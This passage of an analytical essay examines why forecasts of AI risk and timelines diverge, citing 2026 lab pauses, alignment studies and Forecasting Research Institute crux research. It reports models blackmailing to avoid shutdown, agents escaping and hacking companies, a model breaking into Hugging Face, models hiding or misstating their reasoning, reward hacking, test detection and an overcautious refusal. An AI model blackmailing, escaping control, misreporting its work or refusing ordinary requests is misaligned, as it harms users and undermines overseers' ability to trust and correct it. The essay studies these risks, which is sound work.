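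According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task, to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AIs will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. He doesn't treat any of his numbers as exact. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that in a public lecture in Toronto that month, he declined to give a number and said the danger was plausible enough to prepare for whether the odds were 5%, 50% or 90%.

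### What the good behaviour of present AIs shows

Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people if they vastly outnumbered and outthought us. According to Patel, part of the dispute was over how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice".

Two people can observe the same niceness and reasonably learn different amounts from it. Imagine that both start with even odds that training has produced aims that will last. Both think a system with lasting good aims would almost certainly behave well today, with a probability of 95%. They differ about a system whose good behaviour is only a habit that fits present conditions. One thinks such a system would also look good 70% of the time, and the other thinks it would do so only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after seeing good behaviour:

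- the first puts the chance of lasting good aims at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%
- the second puts it at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%

Further good behaviour of the same kind won't bring them together, because what divides them is how to read it.

The case for a large update is that training seems to shape something like a whole character. Irving describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to admire dictators, and others in which good behaviour learned in training spread to other situations. If training shapes traits together, a model that is honest and helpful in thousands of ordinary situations may well stay so in strange ones. Irving recalls that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, held a similar view when they both worked at OpenAI. Around 2018 or 2019, they sketched on blackboards the idea that one could train a model on good behaviour,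 scale it up and expect that behaviour to generalise.

Irving distrusted the idea then and still does, partly because of his work at DeepMind on a model called Sparrow. The team trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and it became fairly good at this. When they then taught it to write poetry, it wrote horribly racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a more capable one would surely apply the rule to poems too. Irving accepted that generalisation may improve with capability but thought developers rely on it too much. He gave the example of a current Claude model that had mistaken his question about a rental contract for a cyberattack.

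Reed recounted another argument for optimism, from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Shah argues that companies train models on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a takeover to be worthwhile, so models won't learn to attempt one. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A plan lasting several years might consist of an outline that takes a week to write and many parts that each take less than a week. If Irving is right, forecasts that rely on time horizons measured on short tasks may understate what a badly motivated system could do.

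Researchers disagree about whether present AIs behave well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists the incidents of the past year. It reports that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned in August that things had been much worse. These events are evidence against optimism about AIs' aims, and the delay is evidence against optimism about detection, at least by outsiders. They are less clear evidence about correction, since humanity plainly kept control. Irving cautions that limited ability may have kept the damage small. He sees no reason why a model that cheats on small tasks would become good once it could do something larger.

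### Why opinions may converge more slowly

People who disagree about capabilities regularly get new evidence. METR measures the time horizons of new models every few months, so anyone who predicted a slowdown can see whether it came. No comparable experiment measures how hard alignment is. Hubinger introduces the problem with a graph by his colleague Chris Olah, which is a good way to state beliefs about that difficulty. It shows how different camps distribute probability over levels of difficulty, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme among the reference points.

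Behavioural tests are good at finding faults but poor at ruling them out. RESI, a research institute whose founders include cryptographers, says testing can't establish that important classes of problems are absent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, has a similar view of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He is optimistic that it can demonstrate misalignment, but says that failing to find any "tells us little".

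If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. A model that handles ten million tasks a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day within that limit. The limit also doesn't extend to different kinds of tasks, such as what *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. Developers can't gather thousands of results from such situations, since a single failure might be irreversible, so they have to test on safe inputs and infer how the model would behave on dangerous ones.

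The model may also detect that it is being tested. If it does, a high score is weak evidence of how it behaves when it detects no monitoring. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discusses Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This difference in measurability could make alignment look like a growing source of disagreement even if nobody changes their mind about it. Suppose capabilities and alignment each contribute 4 units to the variance in people's risk estimates. If new measurements reduce the capabilities part to 1, alignment's share rises from half to 80%. The usual explanation, that people disagree mostly about alignment, would then become correct only because they disagreed less about capabilities.

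Forecasters' dates still range from 2027 to the 2050s. The difference in how well capabilities and alignment can be measured can also be overstated. The capability questions that matter most to risk, such as whether a software explosion would continue for many doublings, have no settled measure, and researchers can measure some parts of alignment, as results from 2026 show.

### Results that point both ways

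In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. Training a model directly on similar scenarios lowered its blackmail rate, but the improvement did not extend to separate audits of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

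Training that looked quite unlike the test worked better. The team trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. Kutasov and colleagues suspect the advice training helped because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the right answers.

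This is evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the cases a model was trained on, which is what Irving doubts. It also supports his view, because it shows that a nearly perfect score can hide how a model behaves elsewhere. People had invented all the situations and could grade them, so none lay beyond the phase shift he is worried about.

Training for one good trait can also damage another. Irving told 80,000 Hours about work by David Africa at the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that training a model to be consistent could accidentally make its written reasoning harder for people to follow. This makes problems harder to detect, because overseers read that reasoning for signs of trouble. A separate paper described a much lighter kind of training that more or less fixed the problem.

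Interpretability might make up for some of that loss, but Henry reports that Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research, including his own, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Nanda still thinks the work is worthwhile for the systems that come before it. This is an expert's judgement, not a test result, but it should lower the confidence of any forecaster who counts on reading a superintelligence's aims directly.

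Christiano's hope that AIs will finish the alignment work depends on someone being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Irving thinks AI could speed up theoretical work more than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. Resolution is betting heavily on automation partly for that reason. But a proof about a simplified model of superintelligence is only as useful as the model is realistic, and somebody still has to judge how realistic it is.

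Debate between AIs might help people judge alignment research, but Irving says that current models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of argument. Experiments with them therefore provide little evidence about systems that could keep up an argument for hours. If alignment research stays hard to judge while other abilities improve, AI could write far more proposals than anyone can evaluate.

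### Which evidence should count

People who accept all of these results may still disagree about whether the results justify any action. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compares science to a court. A court excludes rumours and a defendant's shifty manner, even though both carry some information, because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse. Science likewise admits only evidence strong enough to persuade people who start from different assumptions, so it reaches the truth more slowly than the most far-sighted individuals do. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that scientific consensus took about eighty more years.

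Arguments about superintelligence are speculative in the same sense that Arrhenius's were, and AI changes too fast for research at its usual pace to keep up. Cotra's example is a METR experiment which found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on. They didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. If researchers struggle to measure how existing tools affect programmers, they will find it much harder to establish how a superintelligence would behave before one exists.

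Narayanan and Kapoor took the opposite side in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A probability can be reliable if it rests on many similar past cases, as an insurer's does, or on a well-tested theory, as the odds of an asteroid strike do. They argue that estimates of extinction from AI have neither basis, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement, and nobody can build up a track record of predicting extinction. In their view, a government that restricted people's freedom because of such estimates would be imposing one group's contested beliefs on everyone else.

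Cotra strongly disagrees with them about the danger but has more sympathy for this argument than most people who share her worries do. She suspects that looser standards of evidence would lead to vaccine bans more often than to careful rules for AI.

The objection is strong against anyone who defends a policy on the grounds that p(doom) is 20% rather than 2%, but Christiano and Irving both disclaim that kind of precision. The objection is weaker against their position that the danger is plausible and that waiting for agreement could mean waiting too long. It also applies to low estimates, since nobody can verify a figure of 0.1% either. The remaining dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof, and better measurements of AI would settle only part of it.

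Cotra thinks a useful scientific consensus could still form in time. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and both have since happened. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting round safeguards. These examples can reduce disagreement about whether present systems have the intended aims and how quickly their makers notice when they don't. They are much less direct evidence about whether good aims would persist in a system far beyond human ability, which is what Irving and the optimists disagree about most.

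## How alignment and control problems change the dates

Doubts about alignment can change when AI arrives as well as what happens afterwards. If a company stops training because it can't contain its model, or a government blocks a release because nobody can show that it is safe, the date moves even though nobody has changed their view of what is technically possible. If this delay claim is right, uncertainty about timelines does come from alignment and control. How far it holds depends on which date people are forecasting and how long a delay they expect.

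### Three dates for one system

AI can be said to reach a given level of ability on at least three dates. The capability date is when developers could first build such a system if nobody deliberately delayed it. The laboratory date is when a company has one running, and the release date is when outsiders can use it. A forecaster who gives a date for AGI may mean any of the three. The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher would work inside a company, so its arrival is a laboratory date, while LEAP forecasts a release date because its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system.

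In 2026, a gap became visible between when a lab has a model and when it releases it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased Claude model to help produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. In August, Anthropic described another unreleased model, "Model 2", that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

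A gap like this can have causes other than safety problems. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them. Some of a model's abilities can also be released later than the rest. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on September 1 that it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

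### What a conditional forecast leaves out

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The forecast therefore leaves out the largest effect that worries about alignment could have on the date. Christiano attached a similar condition when he told Patel there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

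Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Dates depend on their choices too. Forecasting a date on the assumption that nobody slows down is useful, because people deciding whether to slow down need to know what would happen otherwise. But people who repeat the date without that assumption turn it into a different forecast. And if companies pause for three years and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2031, it will be very hard to tell whether the forecast of 2027 was right.

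An unconditional forecast has to add the chance of a slowdown, *q*, and what would happen during one:

chance by a given date = (1 − *q*) × chance without a slowdown + *q* × chance with one

Suppose someone accepts Christiano's one in three as the chance that superintelligence arrives within the year without a slowdown, puts the chance at 5% with a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Their unconditional chance is 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 25%. Another person who expects no slowdown might also say 25% because they think the technology is less advanced, so the two can give the same number while disagreeing about both capabilities and politics.

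The chance that AI arrives by a given date if there is a slowdown is the hardest part to estimate, because a one-year pause may delay AI by less than a year. Competitors may carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic said that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader would reach some ability in March 2028 and its nearest rival in June, a year's pause by the leader alone would delay the first arrival by only three months. A company may also keep buying chips and collecting ideas during a pause, then progress faster than usual once it ends.

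### Misalignment as a brake on research

Misalignment could slow AI development without anyone ordering a pause. The debate that Patel hosted covered Erdil's view that misalignment itself would slow self-improvement. Unreliable automated researchers produce less usable work. If an AI games the measure of success or hides a failed experiment, somebody has to find the problem and redo the work. A company with a million automated researchers might be able to trust only a fraction of their results.

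In the equation for the software feedback loop, progress accelerates if λ (how much extra effort helps) is larger than β (how quickly ideas become harder to find). Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.6, and people can use only half of what the AI researchers produce. The growth rate falls to 0.5^0.8, or 57%, of what it would have been, so a doubling that would have taken six months takes more than ten. Progress still accelerates, because λ is still larger than β.

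The result is different if AI becomes less reliable as it improves. Suppose all its work is usable at first, and each doubling of software quality cuts the usable share by 16%, leaving about 18% after ten doublings. Usable effort then rises with software quality to the power 0.75 instead of in direct proportion. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.8 gives 0.6, which equals β, so the loop no longer accelerates. If the usable share fell any faster, each doubling would take longer than the last. Erdil's argument is therefore much stronger if misalignment gets worse with capability than if it wastes a constant share of the work.

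Kokotajlo's forecast leaves less room for this slowdown, because his warning to Patel that people will probably lose control depends on misaligned systems being able to keep progressing rapidly. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and warn against using a misaligned one to improve AI further. That warning would be unnecessary if a misaligned system couldn't do the work. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, a system must already be useful enough to replace human researchers, despite any misalignment. Unreliability could delay that milestone, but it would have to get worse afterwards to stop further progress.

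The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. People familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced internal models told Mills that the models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which makes their work harder to check. Those same models produced breakthroughs that shocked researchers, so any slowdown from these problems hasn't prevented fast progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring, which is one part of the checking, needs about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it monitors. On a fixed stock of chips, that would leave 83% as much power for the work itself. With λ at 0.8, growth would be about 14% slower, which is a modest effect unless the monitoring has to become much more thorough.

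AI systems might also slow AI development on purpose. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) considers the argument that an AI would hesitate to build a successor whose goals might differ from its own, and might refuse altogether if alignment is hard enough. frmsaul likes the argument but doubts it, partly because machines may have "wider" values than people. A future with almost everything people care about could still be terrible if one important thing were missing, whereas an AI might be content with a successor only roughly like it. Alignment would then be hard for people but easy for AIs, and concern about their successors' goals would not stop AIs from building them.

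Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown still include the kind of slowdown Erdil describes, because nobody chooses it. A forecaster who extends a measured trend has already allowed for how unreliable today's models are, but not for models becoming less reliable.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its AI development after two events. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on August 7 OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed each kind of work once it met stricter security standards. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, OpenAI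 said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

These delays were partial. Some research resumed under the new controls, and OpenAI continued with smaller training runs. Astra's release doesn't seem to have slipped far either. OpenAI slowed the model down, but less than four weeks later it announced that Astra was coming soon.

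OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains such models without live internet access and requires one review before its staff can use a research model and another before release. A safety problem found in either review can delay the next stage, widening the gap between the dates when a model is trained, used internally and released.

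Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result, and that more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

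Not all of this is a problem of alignment or control. Misuse filters are meant to stop people from doing harm with a model that does what they ask, and protecting a model's weights is meant to prevent theft. OpenAI's September pause fits the delay claim best, because a model had got past the limits people had set for it. The motives for the August measures and Anthropic's training delay were mixed.

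Published promises would have been a poor predictor of which AI companies paused. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level, and it did pause. Anthropic had once committed to stop training powerful models that it couldn't control. It dropped that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but still delayed its training nine months later.

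Mills's report of November 24 makes clear that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding models back, but the length of the delay can't be measured without knowing when they would otherwise have released them. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the more powerful models can be released safely. Some of her sources think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage.

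If companies kept their best models for themselves, forecasts of when an ability will be released would depend almost entirely on control, since the ability could exist for years without going on sale. Forecasts of when it will first appear in the laboratory might hardly change.

### The proposed limits

Amodei wants a law to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. A company that trained a much more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. This is a proposal to Congress and has not delayed anything. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts with the longer wait he recommends for everyone.

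The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a voluntary wait of 14 days for each generation of Claude is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

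As Häggström recognises, even this is generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. People could keep working with the previous model. If that model let them work at 80% of the pace the new one would allow, each 14-day wait would delay progress by less than three days, and each 90-day wait by 18. Six 90-day waits would delay the outcome by about three and a half months.

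On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, The Next Web reported. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman had already called chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The companies have not agreed to any such limits, so these have not delayed anything either.

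A wait of fixed length would move the forecast date by a roughly known amount and add little uncertainty. Altman and Brockman's limits could add more, because a new level of ability would arrive only once companies could both build it and show it was safe. If the safety evidence might take anywhere from one year to twenty, the arrival date would be uncertain even if the technology were predictable. Anthropic's current delay adds a little of this uncertainty, since the company will extend it if its safeguards aren't ready by January.

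### How much uncertainty a delay can explain

How much delay adds to the uncertainty about a date, relative to the total, depends on how uncertain a forecaster already is about capabilities. Suppose the date of some system is its capability date plus an independent delay, with a 40% chance of a five-year delay and a 60% chance of none. The variance of the delay is 0.4 × 0.6 × 5², or 6. Variances of independent quantities add, so delay's share of the total variance is 6 / (6 + V), where V is the variance of the forecaster's capability date.

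| Standard deviation of the capability date | Variance from capabilities | Variance from delay | Delay's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2.25 | 6 | 73% |
| 8 years | 64 | 6 | 9% |

Both forecasters hold the same belief about slowdowns, which makes each one's average date two years later. Most of the first forecaster's uncertainty about the date comes from whether people will hold AI back, but this isn't true of the second. Kokotajlo's August forecast was about as narrow as the first forecaster's, since his 80% interval for an automated coder spanned a little over three years. Ord's was much wider than the second forecaster's.

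Even for the first forecaster, delay accounts for most of the variance only because the possible delay is long. If the forecaster instead gave a 40% chance to a six-week delay like Anthropic's, delay would account for about 0.1% of the variance. With an 18-month delay, the most that six waits of 90 days could produce, the share would be 19%. The delays that companies announced in 2026 were all far shorter than five years, so anyone who attributes most of their uncertainty to delay is assuming that a much longer halt is possible.

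### When faster progress makes delay more likely

The events of 2026 suggest that delay and progress are linked, although the example treats them as independent. OpenAI slowed down partly because Astra might have become too good at hacking, and cited rapid progress in its own research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the sharp acceleration of AI since the summer was one of his two reasons for changing his mind about the pace.

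Suppose the capability date is either 2027 or 2030, and the chance of a five-year delay is 60% if it is 2027 and 20% if it is 2030. The expected delay is three years in the first case and one year in the second, so the average arrival date is 2030 or 2031. Two people who disagree by three years about when the technology will be capable enough could therefore publish arrival dates that include the expected delay and are only a year apart, and seem to agree about capabilities more than they do.

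The total variance also falls, from 8.25 to 5.25, because early capability dates now tend to come with long delays. As with interacting beliefs about risk, there is no longer a single correct way to divide the variance between capabilities and delay. Learning the capability date first reduces it by only 5%, leaving 95% for delay. Learning first whether there will be a delay reduces it by 64%, so delay accounts for most of the uncertainty in either order. For the second forecaster, whose possible capability dates are 16 years apart (a standard deviation of eight years), delay's share is between 1% and 9%, so the link between early dates and long delays makes little difference to the conclusion.

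The link also makes the phrase "assuming no slowdown" ambiguous. If it means that nobody would slow down whatever happened, the chance of 2027 in this example remains 50%. If it means counting only the cases where no slowdown occurs, the chance falls to one in three, because fast progress would usually have provoked a delay. Models of technical progress, such as the AI Futures Project's, give the first kind of estimate. Anyone who combines a timeline estimate with a separate estimate of the chance of a slowdown needs the second kind, or early dates will look too likely.

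Faster progress could instead make delay less likely. A law such as the one Amodei wants takes time to pass, and AI could advance too far for the law to help before Congress votes. If the figures are reversed, so that the chance of delay is 20% after an early capability date and 60% after a late one, the total variance rises to 11.25. The average arrival dates become 2028 and 2033, so a three-year disagreement about capabilities becomes a five-year disagreement about when AI arrives.

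## What studies of the disagreement have found

Two groups of researchers have tried to identify the specific points on which people disagree about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together and asked what would change their minds. A team from three business schools used language models to compare arguments that guests made on a podcast.

### Eight weeks of argument

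In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate changed neither group's estimates much. Critics suggested that the participants hadn't spent long enough on the subject, or hadn't met anyone who could argue the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the full results, and an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* followed in 2025.

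The institute recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts, and all 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far the field as a whole disagrees.

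The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In about 35 moderated video calls, a sceptic and a concerned participant summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

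The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a closing survey each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group had. The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain it either, because the concerned group gave a 32% chance to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%.

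### How to score a crux

The participants and the institute's staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Everyone then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the risk of catastrophe if it did.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. One score, the value of information, is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own belief. They give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If it does, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. On average, the answer will move her estimate by 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or 5.6 percentage points.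 The possible rise and fall must contribute equally to that average, because if Alice expected to end up more worried, she should be more worried already.

Percentage points are a poor unit for someone whose estimate is 0.1%, so the actual score uses logarithms. The published figures fit this formula:

value of information = H(*p*) − [*c* × H(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × H(*p*₀)]

Here *p* is the person's present estimate of the risk, *c* is the chance that the event happens, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the risk if it does and if it doesn't. H(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*) measures uncertainty, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For Alice, with logarithms to base 10, the formula gives 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045. That is about 2% of her present uncertainty, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Even the best 2030 questions scored close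 to 2% for the typical concerned participant.

Value of discrimination measures how much two people should expect an answer to reduce the disagreement between them. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Blake and Yael, the aliases of two participants, gave these figures:

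| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging the two people's odds of a positive finding gives a 22.2% chance. The expected gap afterwards is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point less than the current 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points because they measured it as 5.35% on a logarithmic scale and applied that percentage to the current gap. By either calculation, the best crux they found would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

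The small convergence that Blake and Yael expect would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR didn't find these abilities, which is the more likely result. If METR did find them, the two would be further apart than before.

### Would agreement about capabilities close the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that no single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, because people would already disagree less if one existed. But Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair whose disagreement would be almost entirely settled by one question. One person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove 99% of the gap.

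A disagreement purely about capabilities would look like that. The median answers of the real participants look quite different:

| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (by 2030) | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked (by 2030) | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
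| A robot controlled by AI assembles a complex model car from written instructions (by 2030) | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.20% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 26% | 0.5% |

The groups disagreed about all four events, by factors of 4 to 25. Even when they assumed an event had happened, their estimates of the risk differed by factors of 25 to more than 100.

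The two groups' different beliefs about economic growth explain little of their disagreement about risk. Without such growth, the sceptics put the risk at 0.10% and the concerned group put it at 19.75%. If the sceptics changed only their chance of growth, adopting the concerned group's 43%, their overall risk would rise from 0.11% to 0.27%. If the concerned group instead adopted the sceptics' 2%, their overall risk would fall from 22.4% to 19.9%. On a logarithmic scale, the disagreement about growth explains 17% of the gap in the first case and 2% in the second. The calculation is rough because it combines medians that come from different people, but no plausible correction would make growth the main cause.

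This is the study's strongest evidence for the claim that people differ about risk because they differ about alignment and control. One weakness is that the questions are about explosive growth, which is an ambiguous sign of danger. Ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. One concerned participant reasoned that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, it had probably also survived the arrival of superintelligence.

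The groups may also have imagined different events when they read the same words. One sceptic, under the alias James, pointed out that an AI might have the abilities in the METR question "but only barely". A worried participant is more likely to picture a system that can hold out against a government. If so, the groups still disagreed about capabilities after supposedly assuming the same ones.

### The same century but different dates

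Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The concerned group's median probability was 88% and the sceptics' was 90%. From these forecasts alone, one could fairly say that the two sides disagreed about everything except capabilities.

But people who agree that something will happen by 2100 can still disagree by up to 77 years about when. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants added that such a change needn't be bad.

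The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting centuries to pass between powerful AI and AI dominance. AI might master most intellectual work but still need people for a long tail of important tasks, as had happened with self-driving cars. AI would need physical skill to control resources, and that might come much later than intellectual skill. Developers might also run out of useful training data. These are beliefs about capabilities, and experiments or experience with better AI could test them. Another of the sceptics' beliefs is partly about control. They gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

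Timing matters just as much in a survey that covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
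| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate is less than five times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe alone. Much of the original gap was therefore about how bad the outcome would be. Over the whole thousand years, the groups gave 40% and 30%, and most of their remaining disagreement was about when it would happen.

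The sceptics therefore did not trust AI to stay safe indefinitely. James said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. Similar reasoning may explain why superforecasters reviewing Carlsmith's premises gave very low odds of disempowerment by 2070.

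Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. The first is about capabilities and the second is about alignment. The third depends on both AI's abilities and people's defences, and the fourth is largely about control. They don't estimate how much each source contributes.

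### What each group was unsure about

The questions that would most change the concerned group's minds were mostly about alignment, while those that would most change the sceptics' minds were about deadly technology and AI visibly seeking power. This table gives some of the highest-ranked questions for 2030 and the share of a typical participant's uncertainty that each would remove.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
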